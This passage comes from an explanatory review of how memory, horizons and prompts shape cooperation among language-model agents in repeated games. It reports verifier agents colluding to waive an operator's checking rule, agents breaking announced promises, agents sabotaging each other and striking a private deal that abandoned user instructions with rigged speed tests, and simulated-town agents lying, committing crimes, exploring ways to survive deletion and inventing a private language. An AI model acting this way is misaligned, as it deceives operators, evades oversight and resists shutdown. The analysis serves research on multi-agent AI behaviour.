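One test counts words in the written reasoning. Forward-looking terms such as "future" and "long-term" made up 50% of the matched words in the immune combinations at 80 rounds and 34% in the others. The remaining matches came from an opposing list, with terms such as "risk", "betray" and "pattern". However, the forward-looking list also includes "forgive", "win-win" and phrases about maintaining cooperation, so a model that has decided to cooperate scores highly whether or not it looked ahead. The opposing list includes "consistently",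 which Llama 4 Scout used while explaining why it should keep cooperating.

In a separate count, defensive words were about as frequent at 80 rounds as at 2, while cooperative words became less frequent, falling 57% for GPT-OSS-20B. An agent that has stopped cooperating will write less about cooperation, so the counts can't establish whether the wording or the behavior changed first.

### Replacing the record

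A stronger experiment kept the prompt at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The table compares these agents' trust game results with those of agents that saw 80 real rounds or only two.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds | 2 real rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9 | 97.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2 | 87.9 | 45.0 |
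| Gemma 3 12B | 9.5 | 84.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 45.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 36.3 | 28.7 |

This rules out the length of the prompt as the main cause. In every model, the long invented record also produced more cooperation than a short real one, so a long memory is harmful only when it is full of defections. When 40 of the 80 rounds were real, most of the benefit was gone.

The experiment is only weak evidence about foresight, though. An agent that sees 78 rounds of good conduct has good reason to trust its partner, however far ahead it looks. Trust therefore explains the result at least as well as a shrinking horizon does.

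### Unequal memories

Liu and colleagues also paired an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the short history cooperated more in all five models tested, for example 32.3% against 4.2% for Llama 4 Scout. Both agents played the same game, so the difference can't come from one pair starting worse than another. But only one player in this trust game gains by betraying a cooperative partner. Player 1 had the short history in all the reported results, so its role may explain part of the gap.

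The public goods game avoids this problem because all three players have the same role. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short history played two with long histories, it contributed 37.7% of the time and they contributed 5.0%. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 70.6% and 48.8%. With Llama 4 Scout there was hardly any gap, and the mixed groups cooperated more than groups in which everyone had a short history. This higher cooperation is contrary to Liu and colleagues' claim that a single agent with a long memory spreads distrust.

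This is the cleanest test of history length, since all players play the same game and are told the same thing about its future. It doesn't test the planning horizon, because seeing less of the past doesn't make an agent plan further ahead.

The lone GPT-OSS-20B agent, which had the short memory, also earned about 0.33 points a round less than each of its partners, because it contributed more to the common pot and every player gets the same share. Full cooperation in this game earns each player 1.5 points a round.

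### Removing the written reasoning

In another version, the agents gave only their choice, without reasoning. With 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 then cooperated 100% of the time in the trust game, compared with 6.9% when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues give the largest gap between the two versions for each model, which makes the effect look more uniform than it was. Across all 28 combinations at 80 rounds, dropping the reasoning raised cooperation in 17, lowered it in four and made no difference in seven. Gemma 3's cooperation in the public goods game fell from 53% to zero without reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game fell with longer history even without reasoning, from 90.6% at two rounds to 1.6% at 80.

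The result fits poorly with the explanation based on foresight. If these models cooperated because they looked ahead in their written reasoning, removing that reasoning should usually have made them cooperate less. Llama 3.3 seems to cooperate by default in the trust game, and its written reasoning makes it cooperate less by listing past defections.

### Training a model to look ahead

In the most ambitious test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on written reasoning from six models in the public goods game. They kept only passages with many forward-looking terms, and another language model scored these for how much they looked ahead, how coherent they were and how specifically they referred to the history. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 1,843 passages and trained on 1,751 of them. The table gives Mistral-7B's percentage of cooperative choices before and after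 training.

| Game | Before, 2 rounds | After, 2 rounds | Before, 80 rounds | After, 80 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 96.9 | 100 | 85.3 | 100 |
| Public goods | 74.9 | 99.9 | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 25.2 | 71.0 | 16.6 | 95.9 |
| Trust game | 37.8 | 92.1 | 34.8 | 100 |

At 80 rounds, cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 points, even though three of the four games were not in the training data. The model can't simply have copied an answer, because the cooperative option had a different label in the traveler's dilemma. It also did about as well as before on math, general knowledge and coding tests.

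However, 98% of the selected passages ended in a cooperative choice. Liu and colleagues didn't select passages by the choice made, but their search terms included "mutual benefit", which an agent about to defect has little reason to write. They concede that this design reduces but does not eliminate the risk that the model simply learned to cooperate. That risk looks serious because, in the trust game, 54 of the 65 points gained with 80 rounds of history also appeared with two, when there was hardly any past to distract the model. Most of the change in that game was therefore a general rise in cooperation, not an improvement in how the model handled a long history.

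The experiment lacks a case where looking ahead favors defection. In the weekly swap, a tuned agent could be told that next Friday's swap has only a 20% chance of happening, or be paired with a partner that always sends rejects. An agent that had learned to plan would defect in both cases, while one that had learned to cooperate would keep sending sound parts. A second model trained on cooperative passages that never mention the future would also be a useful comparison. Without such tests, a firm that tuned its purchasing agent this way might get one that any dishonest partner could exploit.

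### Other models and newer ones

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, found a steeper decline in cooperation with far shorter records. A hundred agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash, each with a randomly assigned personality, moved around a simulated two-dimensional space and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors. Cooperation fell from 90% with no memory to 26% with one remembered round per neighbor and 8% with three. Without assigned personalities, it fell from 96% to 51%.

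Their agents cooperated without memory, unlike most of those in *The Memory Curse*, probably because they could see whether each neighbor was currently cooperating and could move away. The simulation also switched each agent's choice at random 3% of the time. In a cluster of 17 neighbors, there was a roughly 40% chance each round that at least one choice would be switched, and agents with a memory kept a record of it. Sentences about the past became more negative as memory grew, even in the first 30 rounds. That agrees with the trust explanation, but half the agents started out defecting, so the negative sentences could also reflect the many defections in the early records.

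The effect of a longer record varies by model. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2 settled into steady defection, as the researchers expected, when it saw only the last ten rounds. When it saw the whole history of a 100-round game, it drifted back to full cooperation. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 behaved the same regardless of record length. The patient pricing agents that Keppo and colleagues tested saw up to 100 earlier rounds and still kept prices above the competitive level.

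Tewolde and colleagues ran the closest test on newer commercial models, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and three other model versions. In the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed partner, it made little difference whether agents saw two, three or four past rounds, or whether δ was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. When agents met a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent record, they cooperated more when those records were shorter. They also cooperated more when δ was lower, which is the opposite of what theory predicts.

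Too much information about strangers also seemed to reduce the gains from cooperation. Across four games, agents with a fixed partner achieved 59% of the possible gain. Agents with changing partners achieved 32%, or 23% if they could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved.

These results neither confirm nor contradict the memory curse in frontier models, because the declines in *The Memory Curse* were mostly modest at two to four rounds and became severe at ten or more. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model in that study, was among the worst affected, so size alone may not protect a model.

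### What to keep in an agent's memory

A larger context window can change how an agent treats its partners even if the model and its instructions stay the same. If one of the parts manufacturers plans to give its agent 80 Fridays of records instead of two, it should retest the agent first. The test records should include an early packing error, because an error-free history won't show how the agent responds to a partner's old mistake.

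The simplest remedy is to keep only the records of the last two Fridays. In the weekly swap, this doesn't weaken deterrence as long as the agent retaliates, but the language models with short records often didn't retaliate, and their partners profited. Records of two Fridays are also too few to tell a careless supplier from a dishonest one.

A summary could keep the useful part of a long record in a few lines, for instance that the partner sent sound parts on 78 of 80 Fridays and replaced both bad crates. Liu and colleagues suggest summaries and selective forgetting as future work but didn't test either. Their invented records restored cooperation by hiding real defections, which a firm can't safely do. If the agent writes its own summaries, its distrust may affect them, so ordinary software should count the good and bad deliveries.

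The partner's memory matters just as much, and the owner doesn't control it. If the other firm's agent starts each Friday without a record, attaching a short delivery history to the week's message would let it take past deliveries into account, provided both firms can check the history against their own books. Among competing sellers, however, an operator might wipe the agents' memories on purpose to break up collusion.

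## How conduct changes over long joint work

In the experiments described so far, an agent mostly picks from a short menu, and a formula sets the payoff of each choice. Agents working together write code, send messages, check each other's results and decide when a job is finished, so their conduct can change in ways a short menu doesn't allow. Experimenters have less control over this work, though, and usually can't calculate how patient an agent would have to be to behave as it does. Several explanations can also fit the same result. The agent may be looking ahead, repeating what it did before, drawing a lesson from the record in its context, or just following its prompt.

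### A rule that nobody could follow

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) studies two agents that work through a series of tasks and judge each other's results. The verification rule is impossible to satisfy, and the reward favors accepting the partner's work anyway. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that collusion appeared in 94% of Shi, Zhang and Yang's runs across ten models. Some pairs agreed openly in their messages to waive the rule, and in others one agent privately relaxed it. The 94% apparently counts every run in which both agents accepted at least once, so it doesn't show how long the collusion lasted.

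Cahyono used the same setting to study what happens after collusion has formed. In each episode, two copies of one model each check a different Python function for bugs. They then send each other two messages of at most 200 characters and accept or reject each other's work. Each verdict must be based on the partner's complete log, the record of every step it took. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, so even the shortest is five times as long as two messages allow, and the agents can follow the rule only by rejecting.

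An agent earns 10 points if it judges its partner's work correctly, and 10 more if its partner judges the agent's work correctly. The table shows an agent's expected points per episode, assuming each agent does its task correctly nine times in ten.

| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent accepts** | 18 | 10 |
| **Agent rejects** | 10 | 2 |

Whatever its partner does, an agent earns more by accepting, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, and a myopic agent gains from colluding just as a patient one does. The sellers in the pricing experiments had to resist undercutting each other, but here neither agent gains by betraying its partner. The only barrier to collusion is the operator's rule, and breaking it harms the operator.

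A long planning horizon is therefore not needed to explain how the collusion starts. Fresh agents reject at first and learn from the reward to accept. In the runs that Cahyono kept for his tests, the two agents took on average about six episodes to accept together twice with GPT-6-Luna, three with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and nearly seven with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Pairs that never received a reward didn't collude once in 150 episodes per model.

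### After the reward stops

Cahyono counted a pair as colluding from its second joint acceptance. He saved the pair's history at that point and resumed from it several times, changing one thing each time, to compare each pair with itself. The table gives the percentage of the next four or five episodes in which both agents accepted, for 15 pairs per model.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
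| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, with a notice | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty for accepting, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, agents lose their past chat | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reward stops, agents lose the reasons given for past verdicts | 26 | 99 | 100 |
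| Reward stops, agents lose their private reflections | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reward stops, agents lose all memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is the most useful for separating foresight from the other explanations. Every episode began with the notice that agents would no longer receive rewards. They had no future reward to plan for, however far ahead they looked, and the rule still required rejection. The agents mostly kept accepting. One Gemini agent recalled in its private reasoning that strict adherence had led to failure and that a pragmatic approach had earned rewards. It then wrote, "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn," and accepted.

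Leftover wording in the system prompt, which still asked the agents to maximize their total reward and use completed episodes to improve future ones, doesn't seem to be the cause. When Cahyono deleted that passage for GPT-6-Luna, its pairs colluded in 59% of episodes, compared with 56% before.

The penalty is harder to interpret. Taking 10 points off every acceptance changes the payoffs in the earlier table to 8 when both accept, 2 when both reject, 10 for an agent that rejects while its partner accepts, and 0 for the partner. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which grim trigger can sustain mutual acceptance if δ is at least 0.25. A patient pair had a reason to keep accepting despite the penalty, so this result alone can't rule out foresight. But the audit message came with the same penalty and reduced GPT-6-Luna's collusion much further, from 66% to 19%. The payoffs were the same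 in both versions, so the difference came from telling the agents which rule they had broken.

How well collusion survives also depends on the task. In a pilot with just five pairs, GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of checking code. The pairs colluded in 12 of 25 episodes after the reward stopped without notice, but in only 1 of 25 after a notice. Cahyono notes that he studied only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, and that slower pairs might stop colluding more easily.

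### A new partner

An operator who discovers collusion might replace one of the agents. Cahyono did this by wiping one agent's memory, so a fresh agent took over under the same name. Each pair's next five episodes gave these results.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reward: remaining agent accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| No reward: newcomer accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
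| Reward continues: collusion forms again | 15 of 30 runs | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Reward continues, both agents fresh: collusion forms | 2 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Without the reward, the newcomer always rejected, so no pair colluded. The remaining agent accepted less often than before but did not stop, even though its new partner gave it nothing in return. A planner trying to preserve a profitable arrangement would have no reason to do this. With their old partners, GPT-6-Luna's acceptance rate had been 88% and Gemini's had been 100%. When GPT-6-Luna's remaining agent was notified of the replacement, its rate was still 73%, and none of its 146 explanations mentioned the new partner.

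Collusion usually came back while the reward continued. The old agent was already accepting, so only the newcomer had to learn, and it seems to have learned mainly from the reward. Gemini was the only model whose newcomers accepted clearly more often than agents in fresh pairs (49% against 22%), so there is little sign that newcomers imitated their partners. When the newcomer was a different model, collusion still formed again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

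Cahyono argues that the language models, unlike Q-learning programs, had learned that a summary is enough evidence, whoever the partner is.

One of his pilots supports that reading. After the verdicts, an auditor asked each GPT-6-Luna agent whether its partner's complete log had arrived. An honest "no" cost the partner 10 points. The colluding agents had accepted in 50 of 60 verdicts, but none of them lied to protect its partner. GPT-6-Luna's pairs had never made an open agreement, and their conduct looks more like two agents separately picking up the same shortcut than like a conspiracy. Nine of the 30 DeepSeek and Gemini pairs did begin with an open agreement, so "collusion" describes those nine better.

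### What the record carries

Wiping both memories ended collusion in every pair, so the agents' records must have kept it going. To test the simplest explanation, that a model copies whatever it did last, Cahyono cut some histories off before the first joint acceptance, when they contained mostly rejections, and changed the rule to permit verdicts based on a summary. The agents accepted in 88 of their 90 first verdicts, so they weren't just repeating the record. But the explicit new permission gave them a strong reason to change course, so this is a weak test of habit.

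In a more informative pilot with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, the reward stopped without notice, and Cahyono then let the agents remember only their most recent episodes.

| Episodes remembered | Colluding episodes, 1–5 after the stop | Colluding episodes, 6–10 after the stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 18 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Last five | 6 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Last two | 0 of 25 | Not run |

With a window of two, the agents could still see their latest joint acceptance, but they didn't repeat it. With a window of five, collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of view. A model that copied its recent behavior could have kept colluding with only unrewarded acceptances in view. These agents seem to have relied on the memory that accepting summaries had once been rewarded, which takes neither foresight nor blind repetition. This evidence comes from one model and five pairs, though, and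 DeepSeek kept colluding in nearly every episode no matter which single part of its memory Cahyono removed.

Trimming the record to two episodes ended GPT-6-Luna's collusion, and a short record similarly protected cooperation in *The Memory Curse*. The effect of a longer memory therefore depends on its contents.

The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told colluding agents that they could now send complete logs, then planted faults in one partner's work. Across the three models, the other partner accepted faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, compared with none for agents with wiped memories. If the parts manufacturers find that their agents are accepting crates without an inspection certificate, they should first check whether the form has room for the certificate.

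### Promises over ten rounds

In Cahyono's runs, the agents' messages carried evidence about finished work. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a separate team from Shi, Zhang and Yang) studied messages that announce what an agent is about to do. The games have fixed payoffs again, but the study shows round by round how conduct changes when agents can make promises.

Five agents played ten rounds of one of six games. In each round, an agent privately planned its action and its announcement, made the announcement, and then acted. It did not have to do what it had announced. Afterwards it rated how much it trusted each other player from 1 to 5, and it saw those ratings when it planned the next round.

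In the public goods game, each player has five tokens, and the software multiplies whatever players put into a common pool by 1.5 and shares it out equally. In the diner's dilemma, five diners split a bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish. In the volunteer's dilemma, all players lose heavily unless one gives up a small gain. The table gives the percentage of actions that differed from the announcement. Each row covers 20 groups of five copies of one model.

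| Model and game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, public goods | 100 | 17 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2, public goods | 97 | 62 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, public goods | 89 | 87 | 87 | 91 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, diner's dilemma | 100 | 6 | 22 | 28 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2, diner's dilemma | 90 | 97 | 100 | 94 | 92 |
| GPT-5.2, volunteer's dilemma | 10 | 19 | 36 | 33 | 33 |

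Broken promises didn't increase towards the end. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and game, agents broke promises less often in round 10 than in round 1. Between rounds 9 and 10 the rate fell in 12 of the 18, and the largest rise was four percentage points. This doesn't conflict with the last-round defection that Affonso found. The prompts that Shi and colleagues print never give the total number of rounds, so their agents had no last round to plan for.

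The timing is also evidence against foresight. An agent that wanted to profit from a good reputation, as in the model of Kreps and colleagues, would keep its promises early and break them late. Claude Opus 4.6 agents did the reverse in the public goods game. In round 1, before any of them had a record, they all announced a contribution and then kept all their tokens. They seem to have been reacting to the record, since they became more honest only after they saw the results and gave one another the lowest trust rating.

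Agents that broke fewer promises didn't always treat each other better. In the public goods game, players who contribute an average of c tokens earn an average of 5 + 0.5c. GPT-5.2's agents earned 5.03 in round 10, so they contributed almost nothing, and they kept their promises more reliably because they no longer promised much. Claude Opus 4.6's agents earned 6.07, so they contributed about two of their five tokens. Conversely, Llama 4 Maverick broke 98% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma, but mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and its groups earned 2.99 of the 3.00 that full cooperation brings.

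The prompt probably explains much of the early dishonesty. It instructed each agent to maximize its outcome and had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say in public, which can lead a model to treat the two as independent choices. In the conditions with the most broken promises, agents had already planned more than 90% of the breaches in private.

In mixed groups, the agent that took announcements seriously kept earning less even though it saw every outcome. A single Llama 4 Maverick agent that announced first among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents in the diner's dilemma earned an average of 0.02 a round, while they earned 2.62. It tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but they ordered the expensive one. The gap appeared in round 1 and lasted all ten rounds.

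### Three agents with incompatible tasks

The agents in those games knew that they had rivals. Anthropic tested what happens when agents discover a conflict in the middle of a job. It asked three copies of a Claude model to translate the same Python program, each into a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at the start. Anthropic observed them over four hours, in 120 episodes for each model.

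All the models tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when the others were only following their own instructions. They began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own, and the sabotage became more aggressive as the episode went on. A purchasing agent that mistakes a packing error for deliberate cheating can likewise provoke the hostility it suspects.

Some episodes ended when one agent shut the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some when all three agreed to a truce. Other conflicts never ended. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

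Anthropic suspects that the successful agents were better at foreseeing how others would react, which fits part of the evidence. An agent that looks only one step ahead sees that restoring its own version brings its goal closer. If it looks further, it sees that the others will undo the change and that the cycle could continue indefinitely. But that is as much a reason to lock the others out as to negotiate with them. Mythos Preview weighed a lockout against what it called "an infinite deploy war", and some episodes with the Mythos models began with a lockout that the agents later reversed in favor of a truce. Foresight can therefore explain why an agent wants to end the conflict, but whether it chooses force or a truce depends on what else it cares about.

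The clearest planning came in several Mythos 5 episodes, where the agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but favor Rust. It won, and the other two gave up their versions. The contest ended the conflict peacefully, but two of the three agents abandoned their users' instructions under a deal they had made among themselves.

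The experiment compares models, and newer models differ from older ones in training and general ability as well as in foresight. Anthropic doesn't report whether the agents knew about the four-hour limit, so the experiment can't show whether a known end would have made a truce more or less likely. It is much clearer that the conflict came from the prompts, which gave three agents goals that could not all be met.

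Agents with compatible goals may also avoid conflict by working separately. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes into the shared program, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still had a high rate of accepted changes. A low rate of conflict is therefore weak evidence that agents can cooperate over a long project.

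### Simulated towns

The longest of these experiments come from Emergence, a New York startup that develops AI agents. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns that ran for 15 days, each with ten agents that needed energy to stay alive. The towns began in the same state and differed only in the models the agents ran on. The agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived and committed no recorded crimes, while those running Grok 4.1 Fast were all dead within four days. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports 683 crimes among the agents running Gemini 3 Flash.

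In a fifth town with mixed models, Grok's violation rate was 0.4%, compared with 4.6% in its own town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents adopted their neighbors' norms. That is possible, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and different neighbors may have given them fewer occasions for violence. The reported figures come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues say that the broad pattern held in repeat runs, but they make no statistical claims.

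The company also found crimes easier to count than dishonesty. The Claude town had no crimes, so it would have looked the best-behaved on crime figures alone, but it had the most confirmed cases of any town, 18, of agents falsely claiming to have run out of credits.

A second simulation, which began in late June 2026, used newer models and lasted 16 days. Emergence published the results in September. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes three attacks that the researchers staged, on days 4, 10 and 13. The second was a false announcement that human lawmakers were preparing to shut the town down. Barkley's *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (2026) reports that agents that expected a shutdown explored ways to survive deletion. This may not show planning for a distant future, because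 the researchers supplied the threat and models are trained on many stories in which a machine resists being switched off.

La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that agents also developed private expressions and that the share of messages researchers couldn't understand rose to nearly 55% in the Gemini town. The rise began within the first days, so it required a shared record but not long-term planning.

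Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University told Live Science that open-ended environments make it harder to isolate causes and compare runs. In a town where ten agents have more than 120 tools and live news, any single event has too many possible explanations. Emergence could narrow them down with the method Cahyono used on his pairs, by saving a town halfway through, resuming it many times, and wiping the agents' memories in half of the copies.

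## Where fixed-horizon models break down

Long collaborations rarely have an agreed number of rounds, but theorists often assume one to get a definite prediction. A fixed-horizon model assumes that the agents know the interaction's length T, that T is the same for every agent, that T doesn't change during play, and that the agents use T when choosing their actions. If any of these assumptions is false, the prediction can be completely wrong, even if T is off by only one round.

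### A contract with a chance of renewal

Suppose the two parts manufacturers sign a contract for ten Fridays, as before, but each time a contract runs out, they renew it for another ten with probability q. Both agents play grim trigger and remember what happened under earlier contracts.

On the tenth Friday, cheating gains an agent 2 at once. If the firms renew, its partner then sends rejects for good, and the agent earns 1 instead of 3 on every later Friday. The number of later Fridays it can expect is

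qT + q²T + q³T + … = qT/(1 − q).

Each of them costs the cheater 2, so honesty on the last Friday is at least as good as cheating when qT/(1 − q) ≥ 1, or

q ≥ 1/(T + 1).

With ten rounds, that is 1/11, or about 9%. The earlier Fridays add no further condition, because an agent that cheats before the tenth faces at least one certain Friday of retaliation, which already cancels its gain.

| Contract length (Fridays) | Chance of renewal needed | Expected total Fridays at that chance |
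| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 20% | 5 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 52 | 1.9% | 53 |

In every row, the expected total is one Friday more than the contract specifies. An agent on its last Friday therefore needs to expect only one more Friday, which is the same rule as for open-ended arrangements.

A fixed-horizon model of the ten-Friday contract sets q, the chance of renewal, to zero. It predicts rejects every Friday and a total of 10 for each firm. With a 9.1% chance of renewal, steady cooperation becomes an equilibrium and earns each firm 30 per contract, even though the expected number of Fridays rises only from ten to eleven. Cheating every Friday is still an equilibrium too, but a modeler who rounds 9% down to zero wrongly rules out cooperation.

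The same arithmetic applies to an agent that doubts an announced ending. If it thinks there is a 9% chance that the ten rounds will start over, it can reasonably cooperate in the "last" one. This is another possible explanation for why the Claude Opus models cooperated in the tenth round in Affonso's tests.

The result depends on two conditions. First, there must be no limit on the number of renewals. If both firms know they can renew only once, the twentieth Friday is a known last round, and backward induction rules out cooperation in both contracts. Second, the partner must retaliate severely. If the partner plays the more forgiving tit-for-tat, the chance of renewal must be at least 67% to deter cheating on the tenth Friday, the same threshold as in an open-ended arrangement.

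### A last round that the agents can't see

An interaction can also have a fixed last round that the agents haven't been told about. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) reports on 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas among seven language models. The payoffs were the same as in the weekly swap, and each agent sent a message before every choice. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt showed the current round number and never the total.

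The first release of the study described a different game, in which the length was random but both players knew the maximum. It compared the models' cooperation with the prediction of backward induction, which is defection in every round. That benchmark was correct for the game described, because a known maximum creates a last possible round from which players can reason backward, even if most games stop earlier.

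The agents did not know when the game would end, however, and the second release withdrew the comparison with a game of known length. The right benchmark is a game with an unknown end. Against a grim-trigger partner with these payoffs, an agent can reasonably cooperate if it thinks another round is at least as likely as not. The models cooperated in about 95% of valid choices in rounds 1 and 2, 89% in rounds 9 and 10, and 90% in rounds 11 to 15. These rates are unremarkable when the end is hidden, although they would suggest a striking failure of rationality or a striking degree of goodwill if the end were known.

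An agent that expected the game to stop at a round number such as ten would have defected there. The pooled cooperation rate shows no dip at those points, which suggests that agents generally did not expect the game to end there.

The first release had also reported that cooperation declined over the game and credited one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with strategically timed defections. Pechon-Elkins and Chun traced both findings mostly to a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Kimi K2 often used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, which the software recorded as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of its 1,920 choices. Without those entries, the pooled decline nearly disappears. An agent counting down to a guessed ending would also cooperate less as the game goes on, so anyone testing for planning should count the unreadable answers first.

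The correction doesn't cover the whole analysis. To measure how closely choices follow payoffs, Pechon-Elkins and Chun give each option a score that includes its future value, and they shrink that value once fewer than ten rounds remain, even though the agents couldn't know how many remained. For every model with usable data, the fitted link between this score and the model's choices was at or near zero, perhaps partly because the score suits a game whose length the agents know.

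### No length in the prompt at all

Some prompts give neither a horizon nor a round counter. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) compared such prompts with others that stated a horizon, mainly using Google's Gemini Pro.

One of the two games is a market in which each firm chooses how much to produce and earns 15 minus total output on every unit. Two firms that compete produce 5 each and earn 25. If both cut back to 3.75, each earns about 28.1. A firm that then expands to 5.625 earns 31.6 for one round and leaves its rival with 21.1, so the game works like a prisoner's dilemma. Grim trigger can sustain the lower output if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.53.

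In the other game, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each pays its bid and receives a proportional share. Two agents that value the whole resource at 2 each bid 0.5 in equilibrium and net 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still split the resource equally, but each nets 0.9.

The agents settled at the competitive outcome when the prompt told them to consider only the current round. When the prompt asked them to maximize their total over T rounds, they recognized that the game repeated but changed their choices very slowly, and the result depended on their first moves. When the prompt gave no number of rounds, they seemed to switch at random between myopic and long-term play, and the game became unstable. Yao and colleagues report that this behavior depended heavily on the language model, but they give no figures for it, so the finding is tentative.

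The instability is still plausible, because an agent without a stated horizon has to assume one, and it may assume a different one each round. Its partner sees only the output and can't tell a change of horizon from a betrayal. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues made a rival raise its output to 5.625 for one round, and the agent responded by producing 5. It went back to 3.75 only after the rival cut its output to 2.5. A single myopic round can therefore set off retaliation between two agents that would both have been willing to cooperate.

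Yao and colleagues explain the cooperation they observed by a concern for fairness, which appeared often in the agents' written reasoning. In their model, an agent maximizes its own payoff plus a weight θ times its estimate of the others' payoffs, minus a penalty for unequal actions. After each round, θ becomes

θ = V × (rounds remaining/T) × e^(−λE),

where V is 1 if the agent can see what each rival did and nearly 0 if it sees only totals, E measures how far the rivals exceeded the cooperative level, and λ sets how strongly the agent reacts.

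Because the formula contains T, it can't describe the unstable case, in which the agents had no T. It also fits poorly when they had one. For a ten-round game, it allows a weight of at most 0.6 in round 5 and 0.2 in round 9, but the outputs that Yao and colleagues report imply weights of 1.0 and 0.6. In the final round, an agent produced 5.25, the most profitable reply to a rival producing 4.5. Cooperation therefore held up well until it collapsed over the last two rounds, much as it did with Gemini 3 Pro in Affonso's tests, rather than fading steadily from the start.

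The prompts also contributed to the cooperation. For the bidding game, Yao and colleagues told the agents that lower bids would benefit everyone, and that they should signal with a low bid, match a cooperative partner and punish an exploitative one. The agents then cooperated, which shows that they could follow the strategy but not that they would have found it themselves.

### Different ends for different agents

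Even when both agents have definite horizons, those horizons may differ. Suppose the prompt for firm A's agent mentions only ten Fridays, while firm B's agent also knows that its managers would like to renew the contract. B's agent puts the chance of renewal at 30% and, by the calculation above, sends sound parts on the tenth Friday. A's agent expects nothing after that day and sends rejects. A ends the contract with 32 and B with 27. A fixed-horizon model with T = 10 for both would predict 10 each, and a renewal model with q = 0.3 for both could predict 30 each.

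Agents may have trouble noticing such a difference. Yao and colleagues found that when their agents didn't know a rival's payoffs, they assumed those payoffs were the same as their own. If agents treat horizons the same way, B's agent will assume that A's agent also expects more business.

Message limits create the same problem on a smaller scale. If one negotiating agent can send 30 messages and the other only 20, the negotiation lasts at most 20 exchanges, and only the agent with the tighter limit can anticipate the end.

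### When wording outweighs the horizon

The remaining assumption is that an agent uses the horizon it has. Teo's results already cast doubt on this, since the Qwen models mostly contributed as usual in a round announced as the last. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from small open-weight models playing the prisoner's dilemma. The reasoning models tended to pursue immediate payoffs, but a brief reminder to maximize the total over all rounds made several of them reciprocate more. The reminder may have lengthened the horizon of agents that hadn't been counting every round, or it may simply have suggested that cooperation was the expected answer.

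Two audits from 2026 show how strongly wording alone can affect such games. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), two copies of one language model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the weekly swap, and every prompt stated the number of rounds. Ye and colleagues changed only how the prompt presented the agent's persona, the game or the record of past rounds, and ran each version 30 times. The persona was a strategic player who maximizes long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in its opponent.

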